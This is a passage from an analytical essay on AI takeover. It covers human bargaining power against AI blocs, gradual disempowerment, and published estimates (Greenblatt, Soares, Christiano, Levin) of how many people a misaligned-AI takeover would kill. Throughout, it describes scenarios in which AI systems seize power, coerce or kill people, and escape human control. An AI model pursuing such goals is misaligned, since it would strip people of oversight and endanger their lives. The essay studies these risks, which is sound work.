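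Most people tend to notice that they need to reverse course only after the chance has passed. *AI 2027* places the last plausible moment for human control in December 2027, during a very optimistic holiday season, about two years before Consensus-1 takes over from Agent-5. Kokotajlo has since tried to work out how people could keep that chance open. In a July 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on us. His team's plan is for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development. If the agreement breaks down, they would destroy the data centres built since it was made, so that a new race would start no faster than the old one. They would have to do this while humans still control the data centres.

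## Whether humans could keep a place in the bargaining

Once people no longer controlled the data centres, they would have to bargain, and AI systems would have little reason to offer them anything unless human agreement was useful to them. People would need a large enough share in decisions that the outcome sometimes depended on it. Whether a small share of power is enough for that depends partly on how others divide the rest.

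### When a tenth of all power counts for nothing

In a hypothetical world, three AI blocs hold 40%, 30% and 20% of all power, humanity holds 10%, and any group with more than half can decide a question. Humanity is decisive when a group would win with it and lose without it. This happens only when the 30% and 20% blocs agree with each other against the largest bloc. Together they have exactly half, so humanity's 10% gives them a majority. The largest bloc never needs humanity, because humanity would only bring it to 50%, while either of the other AI blocs would give it a majority.

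The Banzhaf index measures this by counting, for each member, the winning groups that would lose if that member left. A member's index is its count divided by the total of all members' counts.

| Winning group | Combined power | Members it would lose without |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% blocs | 70% | Both |
| 40% and 20% blocs | 60% | Both |
| All three AI blocs | 90% | The 40% bloc |
| 40% and 30% blocs, humanity | 80% | Both AI blocs |
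| 40% and 20% blocs, humanity | 70% | Both AI blocs |
| 30% and 20% blocs, humanity | 60% | All three |
| Everyone | 100% | None |

Humanity gets one of the 12 marks, so its index is 1/12. The largest bloc's index is 5/12, and the other two blocs have 3/12 each, even though one of them holds 50% more power than the other.

If four points move from the largest AI bloc to the smallest, the three hold 36%, 30% and 24%. Humanity keeps its 10% but loses its place in the bargaining. Any two AI blocs have a majority without it, and no single AI bloc can reach one with it, so its index falls to zero.

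Luxembourg was once in this position. From 1958 to 1973 it had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, where a qualified majority took 12. Every other member had two or four votes, so their combined votes were always even and could never reach exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have turned a defeat into a victory. It had real influence only on questions that required unanimity.

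The decision rule matters in the AI example too. If the blocs with 36%, 30% and 24% needed two-thirds of all power to decide a question, humanity's index would rise from zero to one-fifth, because no two AI blocs could win alone. A good constitution might therefore be worth more to humans than a few extra points of power. But someone would have to make the AI blocs obey it, and any two of them could overpower everyone else.

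The index gives every combination of allies equal weight. If each AI bloc in the first world supported or opposed proposals with equal probability, humanity would decide one question in eight. Real blocs would have lasting alliances and rivalries. Humanity's share of decisions would then depend on how often the 30% and 20% blocs joined forces against the largest, ranging from none if they never did to all if they always did.

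Humans might also fail to act as a single bloc. If they split into two factions with 5% each, the 30% and 20% blocs would need only one of them and could deal with whichever asked for less. The game also assumes that one number can measure armies, factories and computer chips, and that the losers accept the result.

### Why AI systems might prefer a deal

A bloc that could take what it wants by force still has to consider what force would cost. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war, a standard tool of political science, to conflicts between humans and AI systems. Suppose the two sides are fighting over everything. If the AI systems would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them a share *c* of the prize, then war is worth *p* − *c* to them. They should accept any deal that gives them at least that much, so the most that humans can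 obtain is

1 − *p* + *c*.

If the AI systems have a 90% chance of winning a war but would lose 10% of the prize by fighting, they can expect 80% from war, so humans could keep up to 20% in a deal. If humans would lose 5% by fighting, their 10% chance of winning leaves them an expected 5%. Any deal that gives humans between 5% and 20% is then better for both sides than war.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Barnett expects AI systems to work largely within existing institutions even after they become smarter than people. He thinks genetically engineered humans would do the same. In a 2024 discussion of Dung's argument for human disempowerment, Barnett added that conflicting values are not enough to cause a war. Simple economic models assume that strangers care nothing for one another, but they don't predict that strangers will normally fight, because trade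 usually leaves both better off.

Rivalry between AI systems could also help humans. Bales points out that if no system were dominant, humans might ally with some systems against others, which would make an attack on humans riskier. In the first voting example, the two smaller AI blocs cannot outvote the largest without humans, so they have a reason to treat humans well. But Bales acknowledges that a group with useful labour may still be easier to coerce than to pay.

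Brennan-Marquez draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful misaligned AI systems would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or pay them no attention. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents, which are easier prey. Humans could try to wipe out jellyfish, but swimming somewhere else is easier. Greater ability would make it easier for AI systems to destroy us, but also easier to avoid us or find other resources. Brennan-Marquez therefore sees no reason to expect greater ability to favour destruction.

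These examples are better evidence that humans would survive than that they would have influence. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops, but bees have no say in where the hives go. Brennan-Marquez even counts some forms of domestication as acceptable outcomes. The number of peaceful relationships between species can also mislead, because most species don't live on anything we want. Rainforest animals do, and Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that human indifference has left many of them much worse off. AI systems that needed land and electricity would compete with people more directly than we compete with jellyfish.

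### How little a settlement could offer

A deal can be better than war and still much worse than what people have now. In the formula above, humans can get no more than the AI systems' chance of losing plus the damage the war would do to them, measured as a share of the prize. If the AI systems have a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would do them damage worth 0.1% of the prize, humans can demand at most 0.2% of it.

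Optimists reply that if AI systems made the economy thousands of times larger, people could own almost none of it and still be richer than they are today. But growth takes time, and people need food and space throughout. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, humanity would occupy roughly 4% of the world's land, but farming now uses about a third.

The early years might also be when AI systems were least willing to share. A system that wanted to spread through space would permanently lose access to some resources with each delay, because the universe is expanding. Leaving farmland and power stations to humans would slow its growth when growth mattered most.

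People could ask for more if they could make war more damaging to the AI systems, for example by threatening to destroy things the systems want. But even using every nuclear weapon on Earth might not do enough damage to systems that were spread widely and could rebuild quickly. Carrying out the threat would also destroy much of what people were trying to keep.

Barnett says the economic models hold even when one side is far more powerful than the other. Goldstein applies them only to AI systems with roughly human-level power, since people who step on anthills have no reason to bargain with ants. The formula suggests that both are partly right. As an AI victory becomes certain and the losses from fighting fall towards zero, a deal that both sides prefer to war may still exist, but humans' share also falls towards zero. So a good chance of peace is a weak reason to risk building misaligned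 AI systems if that peace would leave most people poorer.

### Why anyone would keep the promise

Even a generous settlement is worth little to humans if the AI systems can rewrite it later. Suppose that this year the AI systems have a 60% chance of winning a war in which each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize. Humans could expect 30% of the prize from fighting and could get up to 50% by negotiating. Suppose also that in five years the AI systems will have a 99% chance of winning, and each side would lose only 1%. Humans could then negotiate for at most 2%. If most of the prize lies in the future and nothing can hold the AI systems to an agreement, humans might choose to fight now, even though some settlement would leave both sides better off.

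Goldstein calls this problem a power shift and expects it to be severe with AI systems, because their abilities keep growing and may jump suddenly. He also thinks misjudgment is likely, because AI abilities are hard to measure, a war with AI systems would have no precedent, and the two sides might interpret the same evidence differently. A war would also be hard to limit once it had begun. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's civilians or to stay behind a river because each has civilians and territory to protect, but AI systems may have neither.

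In the discussion of Dung's paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, doubts that AI systems could offer assurances humans would believe. Even if the systems devised a workable guarantee, he argues, people might be unable to tell it from a trick. Dai expects that if humans agreed to peace, they would soon lose their possessions, either all at once or gradually through theft, scams, persuasion and blackmail. Barnett accepts that human misjudgment could cause a war, but notes that people already misjudge one another and most of them still live in peace most of the time.

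To make peace more likely, Goldstein suggests that humans could measure AI abilities more carefully and cap their growth, which would slow the shift in power. They could also give AI systems territory, or let them take part in democratic institutions as citizens. These last two proposals would give AI systems something to lose, but they would also have a downside for humans. As the voting game shows, people could keep their votes and still lose all influence once others had votes too.

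Rival AI blocs might enforce a promise to humans if they feared that whoever broke it would cheat them next. This protection would work best when the blocs are evenly matched, since a bloc that could defeat all the others would not need their trust.

### Living off what people own

Even if property rights held, many people might own too little to benefit from them. Many who expect AI to do most of the work hope that property will protect them, because humans would own the companies, land and machines and live on the income, as landlords do. But Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make wealth extremely unequal unless governments taxed capital steeply and worldwide, or the rich gave away far more than they do now. Ordinary savers often can't buy shares in private AI companies.

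*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that human owners as a group would also lose control of the economy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and ran the government, so they seemed well placed to buy the factories and railways too. Yet within a century or two they had lost most of their power, in many countries without a revolution.

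The main reason is that the valuable forms of capital changed. Landowners knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a factory would earn, so they could not charge the industrialist for its full value. Many new firms also grew from small loans by reinvesting their profits, which left outsiders few chances to buy in. Owners of today's companies could similarly miss out on the industries that AI creates, even if they spread their money across the whole stock market.

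Small losses would add up. If human owners lose a fraction *ε* of their share of the economy in each round of growth, then after *n* rounds they hold

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

of what they started with. If they began with everything and lost 1% of their share each time, they would own half the economy after 69 rounds. If they lost half each time, they would own less than 1% after seven. They could still become richer. If the economy doubled in each round, owners who lost 1% of their share would nearly double their wealth. Millidge expects people to live very well for decades or longer while their relative power disappears.

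The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect because aristocrats did not own the industrialists. If the law treats AI systems as property, whatever one human owner loses goes to another human. Millidge's conclusion requires AI systems that can build up their own wealth. Millidge recommends preventing this, and sees little economic incentive to create such systems when more controllable ones would be just as useful.

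Owning a company is also different from controlling it. Investors rarely know what happens inside the firms they own, and managers make most of the decisions. If AI systems were the managers and worked too fast for shareholders to follow, humans could lose control long before they lost legal ownership.

Humans might also have their property taken from them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that humans might enjoy a long period of comfort while the machine economy grew, but would be in danger once land or energy became scarce. A family living on an acre might then look criminally wasteful to a society that could use the same acre to run millions of digital minds. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever. Dai worries because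 people who consume a great deal and produce little have often lost their property, as landlords did after communist revolutions.

### Losing the place without a fight

Humans could also lose their place in the bargaining through gradual disempowerment, without a coalition or a seizure of power, even if every AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may have protected people more than deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. A state that needs skilled workers has to educate them, whatever its rulers want. People easily overlook this influence because they have never lived without it.

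The economy depends on people both as workers and as customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Once AI systems do most jobs, wages no longer pay for most purchases. Employers would have strong reasons to replace workers, because AI systems are cheap to copy, can run day and night, and fall outside employment law. If students and firms expect AI to do a job soon, they stop investing in training for it, which speeds up the change by leaving fewer people able to compete.

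Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise while people are still needed for some tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. By then, it may be too late for workers to use their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, until almost all of it serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though entertainment is nearly free.

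Culture has also depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An idea that destroyed its believers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such an idea alive without human believers. An early hint came in 2023, when a hostile persona called Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users published their conversations with it, and later models learned from them. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

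People would probably welcome many of the changes. AI companions can offer patience and affection that other people don't always have time for, and AI tools would help human artists. Kulveit and colleagues compare the mildest outcome to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work but have little influence on the wider culture.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Some governments that live mainly on oil revenue need taxpayers less, so they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and pay less attention to everyone else. AI would also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, draft the text and explain it.

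Fixing a problem in one of these systems can weaken people in another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, but citizens would then depend on the state for food instead of funding it through their taxes.

Duvenaud expects this dependence to make politics harsher. People without jobs would have time and a strong reason to campaign for a larger income, and a government might decide that it could not function with a third of the population protesting every day. The government would also no longer need to let people move freely, since they would have no jobs to get to. If the total budget for basic incomes were fixed, citizens would also have reason to silence one another, since a larger payment to one group would leave less for the rest. Duvenaud concedes that this argument weakens if people can persuade the government to increase the total.

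Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They regard limits on AI as mostly temporary, because a country that adopts them could fall behind one that does not. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

### Who would hold the power instead

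Critics accept that people in general could lose power this way, but think the power would more likely go to a few humans or to AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary sense. They argue that as long as AI systems don't lie egregiously to their owners, the law doesn't let them own property, and the great powers stay out of an all-out war, shareholders will still receive the profits and can change what their companies do. If people began to starve while companies built ever more data centres, a politician could easily win votes by promising to feed them. On this view, *Gradual Disempowerment* needs a concrete story in which every human loses, including the shareholders and corrupt officials.

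One of the paper's authors, speaking only personally, has replied that things could go badly wrong even if none of the three conditions fully broke down. Businesses can do great harm through ruthless competition without telling outright lies. AI systems could control wealth that humans legally owned, and shareholders already know little about what their companies do. A chief executive who stops a harmful practice may lose customers to firms that continue it. These points explain why bad outcomes might be hard to stop, but not why rich owners would lose the ability to spend their money as they like. They leave the critics' argument that power would concentrate in human hands mostly intact.

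The two outcomes could also follow one another. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a static society with a permanent ruling caste, and warns that its rulers would have less reason to care about other people. This would make a gradual AI catastrophe more likely. In the future Duvenaud thinks most likely, humans become partly disempowered and misaligned AI systems then take over quickly. Gradual disempowerment would leave people less able to prevent or resist that takeover.

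Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts include processes that make the problem worse but leave out those that could slow it, such as organised opposition. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any account in which today's economy leads smoothly to human irrelevance. It does less damage to the core claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and explain why it might fail. Duvenaud even expects mass protest to provoke repression. Jedlička shows that the outcome is more open than the gradual accounts suggest, and conflict could leave people with either more power or less.

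*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for a loss of influence to count as a disaster: people must lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI is used, and they must have no realistic way of getting it back. Delegating work to AI does not meet these conditions, since people delegate all the time and keep the power to change the arrangement. Formal authority does not protect people if they cannot use it.

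The early stages may favour some people over others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that humans will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. This fits the critics' view that some humans would gain power first. The study also argues that relying on a chatbot's advice can be harmless, as long as it doesn't distort people's view of reality or lead them to judgments and actions that are not really their own.

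People may find it hard to detect a loss of influence while they can still reverse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that, even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition. It suggests tracking human control over long periods to catch a decline early. A ministry could, for example, record how often its officials overrule an AI system. A low number would prove little, because the officials might be agreeing with good advice. The ministry would learn more by having them reverse a decision from time to time and checking whether the reversal lasted.

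## How many people a takeover would kill

Once people could no longer bargain, their survival would depend on the AI systems' goals and how those systems had won. In September 2025, Greenblatt published notes for Redwood Research estimating how many people a takeover would kill. His definition of takeover requires misaligned AI systems to seize effectively all power. If that happened, he expects about half of the people now alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The estimate of half is an average over many possible takeovers, some of which would kill everyone and some almost nobody. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

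### What counts as a death

Greenblatt defines death broadly, to include changing people without their informed consent in a way that they would consider about as bad as dying, or that makes them extremely different people. If an AI system rewired everyone's brain to approve of its rule, everyone would count as dead. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, counts as death if the person did not agree to it and would still object after thinking it over, but not if they consented.

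Extinction means that every human is dead, in the same broad sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. This excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very unlike humans. The estimate also leaves out fates other than death that are as bad or worse.

### Industrial expansion and the cost of sparing people

Industrial expansion is the largest of the three causes of death that Greenblatt describes. After a takeover, AI systems might build factories, power stations and computers until the heat boiled the oceans, or take the planet apart for materials. If they did not care whether people lived, and nobody else gave them a reason to keep people alive, the expansion would kill everyone as a by-product.

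But sparing people would be very cheap. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A rough calculation shows how little of the expanding universe would slip out of reach in that time. A probe that left now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost in a year is about

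3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000,

or one part in 5.5 billion. A month costs one part in 66 billion. AI systems willing to spend even a billionth of their resources on keeping people alive could therefore afford to wait.

AI systems with so little concern for people might not do much for them. Protecting Earth's environment would take more resources than moving people into shelters and then boiling the oceans, and keeping people only as uploads might take as little as a trillionth of all resources. People who lived on in shelters after the environment was destroyed would count as survivors.

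Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least this small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that it would not be enough. The chance that a small motivation exists and works is then

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about 70%. He raises this slightly for two reasons. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is much stronger, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources, and some AI systems may not want to expand quickly at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance of extinction. On average, expansion kills about 30% of people.

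### When slight concern is not enough

Impatient AI systems might not wait even a month. A system that valued everything 10% less for each month it waited would lose a tenth of what it wanted by waiting a month, rather than a 66-billionth. Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, since an impatient system gains less from a long campaign and has more reason to accept a deal from humans.

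A race between AI systems could be deadly even if all of them were patient. Suppose two rivals have equal industries that double every week. If one stops for four weeks to move people to safety, it ends up with a sixteenth of its rival's industry. The one that stops could lose almost everything, even though the delay would barely affect AI systems as a group. Rivals that trusted each other could agree to stop together. So a firm coalition might make a takeover less deadly, though it would also make one harder to prevent.

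AI systems might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny aims that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, because each one still takes attention and planning. Greenblatt thinks AI systems in the middle of a huge industrial project may be better at this, but he does not rule out that they would fail too.

AI systems that cared nothing for people might still spare them because someone else would reward them for it, such as aliens who value human survival and whom the systems expect to meet later. They might also spare people in case their world is a simulation whose makers reward mercy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives an example in which a system that spares people gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. Greenblatt has since guessed that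 about 60% of his expectation that AI systems would care enough to spare people comes from trades like these, with parties that may not exist, and the other 40% from direct concern for people.

### Hostility and the takeover itself

AI systems might want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Their training data is full of humans, so they could end up with strange goals about humans. Someone might also pay them to harm people as a threat against a third party. Greenblatt finds both unlikely. An AI system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now. He estimates an 8% chance that hostile motives lead to many deaths and a 4% chance that they lead to extinction.

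Killing people might also help AI systems to win, or to keep power that was not yet secure, and earlier failed attempts could kill many more. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people, because it would be harder for them to win without doing so. If there are more rogue systems, it is also more likely that one of them would gain from something like a pandemic. But AI systems that still needed human allies would have a reason to kill fewer people. If expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

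His estimate is not higher partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. He also guesses that a large nuclear war, which AI systems might start on purpose, would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The comparison with coups is weak in one respect, because people who seize a country generally want to rule its inhabitants and need them to keep it running, whereas AI systems with enough robots would not need humans.

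| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Hostile motives | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No figure | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The three extinction risks add up to 24%, close to Greenblatt's overall 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives

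0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The 35% roughly follows from the separate figures. They imply that, in worlds where humanity survives, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21% and hostile motives perhaps 3%. The share who escape all three is then 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64%, which leaves about 36% dead.

Multiplying in this way treats the causes as independent, which they probably are not. AI systems that don't care about people would be more ruthless than systems that do, both in seizing power and in using it. Takeovers that kill almost nobody and takeovers that kill almost everyone would therefore both be more likely than this calculation implies.

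### Soares and Christiano on indifference

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, considers survival much less likely. His *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI system completely indifferent to life on Earth could burn plants and animals as fuel to begin expanding sooner, or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, because they might build a second superintelligence that could compete with it. Being useful would not protect people for long. The number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and those that remain are there because some people like horses.

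Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He objected that Soares had not compared the gain from killing people with the strength of an AI system's other motives. He estimated the gain at between a trillionth and a billionth of the system's resources, so even a faint wish for people to live, or to die, would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment or to avoid killing strangers. Christiano knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident that an AI system would not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

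He thought people were more likely to die for other reasons. He considered the most likely to be a conflict between powerful AI systems, in which growing a few days faster could decide who won. Weak systems might also kill people to win, or carry out threats to make humans back down. Other systems might have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

The two disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Soares answered that the post was only about AI systems with no concern for people, and accepted that a system might well care slightly about something like humans. But he expected such a system to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. Greenblatt would presumably agree if the people now alive did not survive the change. Soares also doubted that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expected a single system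 to gain a decisive lead. That would remove the cause of death Christiano thought most likely, but leave everyone dependent on one system's goals.

Another participant replied to the point about a second superintelligence that assigning several superintelligent AI systems to guard each person would take few resources compared with keeping people alive, and far less than a trillionth of all resources. If so, extermination would be convenient for a very powerful AI system but not necessary. Greenblatt, who also took part, at first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later cut this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half would die. He made this large revision without any new experiment, which shows that the evidence only loosely constrains these estimates.

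### Whether a small concern would buy a small share

An AI system might not spare humans even if doing so took only a tiny share of its energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that a system that had enclosed the Sun would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault would not give someone $77 just because they asked. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates that keeping eight billion human bodies alive would take 800 gigawatts. In their view, an AI system would provide that power only if it valued the result more than anything else it could do with it.

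An AI system that cares slightly about people may still leave them nothing, unless it values each additional unit of resources less than the last. A billionth of the reachable universe is still several galaxies, so a system that valued every extra galaxy equally would give people that share only if it valued them more than those galaxies. But if benefits grew as the square root of spending, people would get a billionth of everything even if the system weighted its main goal about 32,000 times as heavily as their welfare.

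Greenblatt means a concern that leads a system to accept small losses however rich it becomes. He thinks most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they could use the galaxy. Such concern is common in humans, but nobody knows whether an AI system that had seized the world would share it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that slight concern would take a form people wanted. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they point out that human conservationists might well remove the parasites that eat animals alive from nature if they had the power. An AI system that liked humans might likewise make changes. If it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might instead hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide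 that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

These are illustrations, not predictions, and people would survive some of them. They give more support to the claim that slight concern would rarely lead to a good future than to the claim that everyone would die.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim certainty that everyone would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save them. They still call the death of everyone "overwhelmingly more likely". *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.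 That figure already accounts for the chance that no takeover happens, so if they expect extinction to come through a takeover, the chance of extinction given a takeover must be at least as high.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes shares many of his intuitions but gives at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care even a little about humans. Only about 1% comes from preferences learned in training, because the commenter expects that developers who could instil real care for humans could also prevent a takeover. Another 1% comes from trade with humans in other branches of reality who aligned their AI. Most of the rest, 5–10%, comes from trade with aliens, who would have to want humans in particular to survive rather than other happy beings in their place.

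### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. He disagrees with Greenblatt mainly about the worlds in Greenblatt's model where expansion kills a large fraction of people and the rest live on. Levin thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back desperately, and would either stop the AI system before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them.

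Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because a crash that about half of the passengers survive requires a narrow range of speeds and angles. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the forum user Linch similarly finds death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than 35%.

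This is a good argument about how deaths would be distributed across takeovers, but it does not by itself raise the average share of people killed. If half of all takeovers killed everybody and half killed nobody, the average would still be 50%. Levin gets a higher figure partly by doubting that AI systems would calculate as carefully as the cost argument requires. Levin argues that when today's models defy people, they have often lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests.

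The 89% also depends on which outcomes count as takeovers. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, or everyone but a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo. There is an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The figure of 89% follows if the first two groups contain all the takeovers and the middle group loses half its people on average:

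(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89.

On this reading, a takeover that killed almost nobody would not count as a takeover. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers of this kind, the average would fall to 33/47, or 70%. The overall risk from AI would be the same, but a larger share of takeovers would leave people alive.

### Where the estimates part

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from two inputs, the chance that AI systems would care slightly about humans and the chance that this would be enough to spare them. Changing one input at a time in the first step of Greenblatt's calculation shows how much each matters.

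| Case | Chance of slight concern | Chance that it is enough | Chance that it saves people from expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's starting figures | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| An unchecked race halves the protection | 85% | 40% | 34% |
| The commenter's doubts about concern | 12.5% | 80% | 10% |

If the commenter's figure is right, expansion alone would kill nearly everyone in about nine out of ten takeovers, unless the AI systems didn't want to expand quickly. No experiment has measured either input for AI systems powerful enough to take over. The tests in which current models protected a human employee are mildly encouraging evidence of concern for humans, but they are weak evidence of what a system would do after years of changing its own goals.

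The death toll also depends on how strong the AI systems are when they seize power. Weak systems may have to kill to win, so a slow, contested takeover is likely to be bloodier at the start. Strong systems can win without killing but can also reshape the planet sooner, so the death toll of a fast takeover depends more on the systems' goals.

Some of the disagreement is about what the numbers measure. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's post, thinks that if humans are disempowered, the species has a more than 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. This is compatible with Greenblatt's 50% average, because the species could survive a disaster that killed billions of people. MacAskill also thinks that in most cases of disempowerment people would feel fairly content about it, which suggests that he uses the term for more than a seizure of power.

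MacAskill's reasons are close to Greenblatt's. Our civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and only a tiny fraction of AI systems would need to care about keeping some people alive. A large coalition is more likely to include one that cares. But that member would have to get its way, and in an uncontrolled race a single system that did not care could ruin the planet for everyone.

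### Whether the number should change decisions

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement about these figures should change few decisions. Someone who lowered their estimate of the share of people a takeover would kill from 90% to 25% should probably act much as before, because a takeover would still leave the survivors without power and probably make the long-run future much worse. Christiano similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation.

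Both views give weight to more than the lives of people alive today. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If so, telling them that they will almost certainly die, when the real chance is much lower, could mislead them about what matters most to them. Soares replied that many people say they have these priorities but would change their minds on reflection.

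Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has reason to worry about AI takeover whether it would kill 25% of people or 90%. If the chance of a takeover were 20%, each person would have a 5% chance of being killed in the first case and an 18% chance in the second. Both are far larger than the risks that most safety rules address.

It matters much more for how fast to build AI. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours speed largely because of the medical progress and prosperity that AI could bring to billions of people alive today. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then save more lives than it cost only if it reduced the chance of a takeover by more than

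0.75% / *f*,

where *f* is the share of people a takeover kills. The delay would have to reduce the chance by 3 percentage points if *f* is 25%, by 1.5 points if it is 50%, and by about 0.8 points if it is 90%. A delay that reduced it by 2 points would be worthwhile on Greenblatt's estimate or Levin's, but not if a takeover killed only a quarter of people.

So for this person, Greenblatt's claim fails when the decision is close. More realistic assumptions would favour delay in most cases. AI would not end all deaths at once, and a takeover would kill children as well as the old, so its victims would lose more years of life on average. Survivors might also lose a great deal under AI rule.

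Someone with these priorities should also value measures that save lives without preventing a takeover. Stockpiles of masks and vaccines, for example, could protect people from a pandemic released in a failed attempt to seize power, even if other AI systems succeeded later. The stockpiles would help much less if most of the deaths came after the takeover, from the expansion.

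## When a takeover that people survive counts as an existential catastrophe

Some philosophers care at least as much about the futures a takeover would rule out as about the deaths it would cause. They call an event that permanently closes off most of humanity's future an existential catastrophe, and a takeover could be one even if nobody died.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

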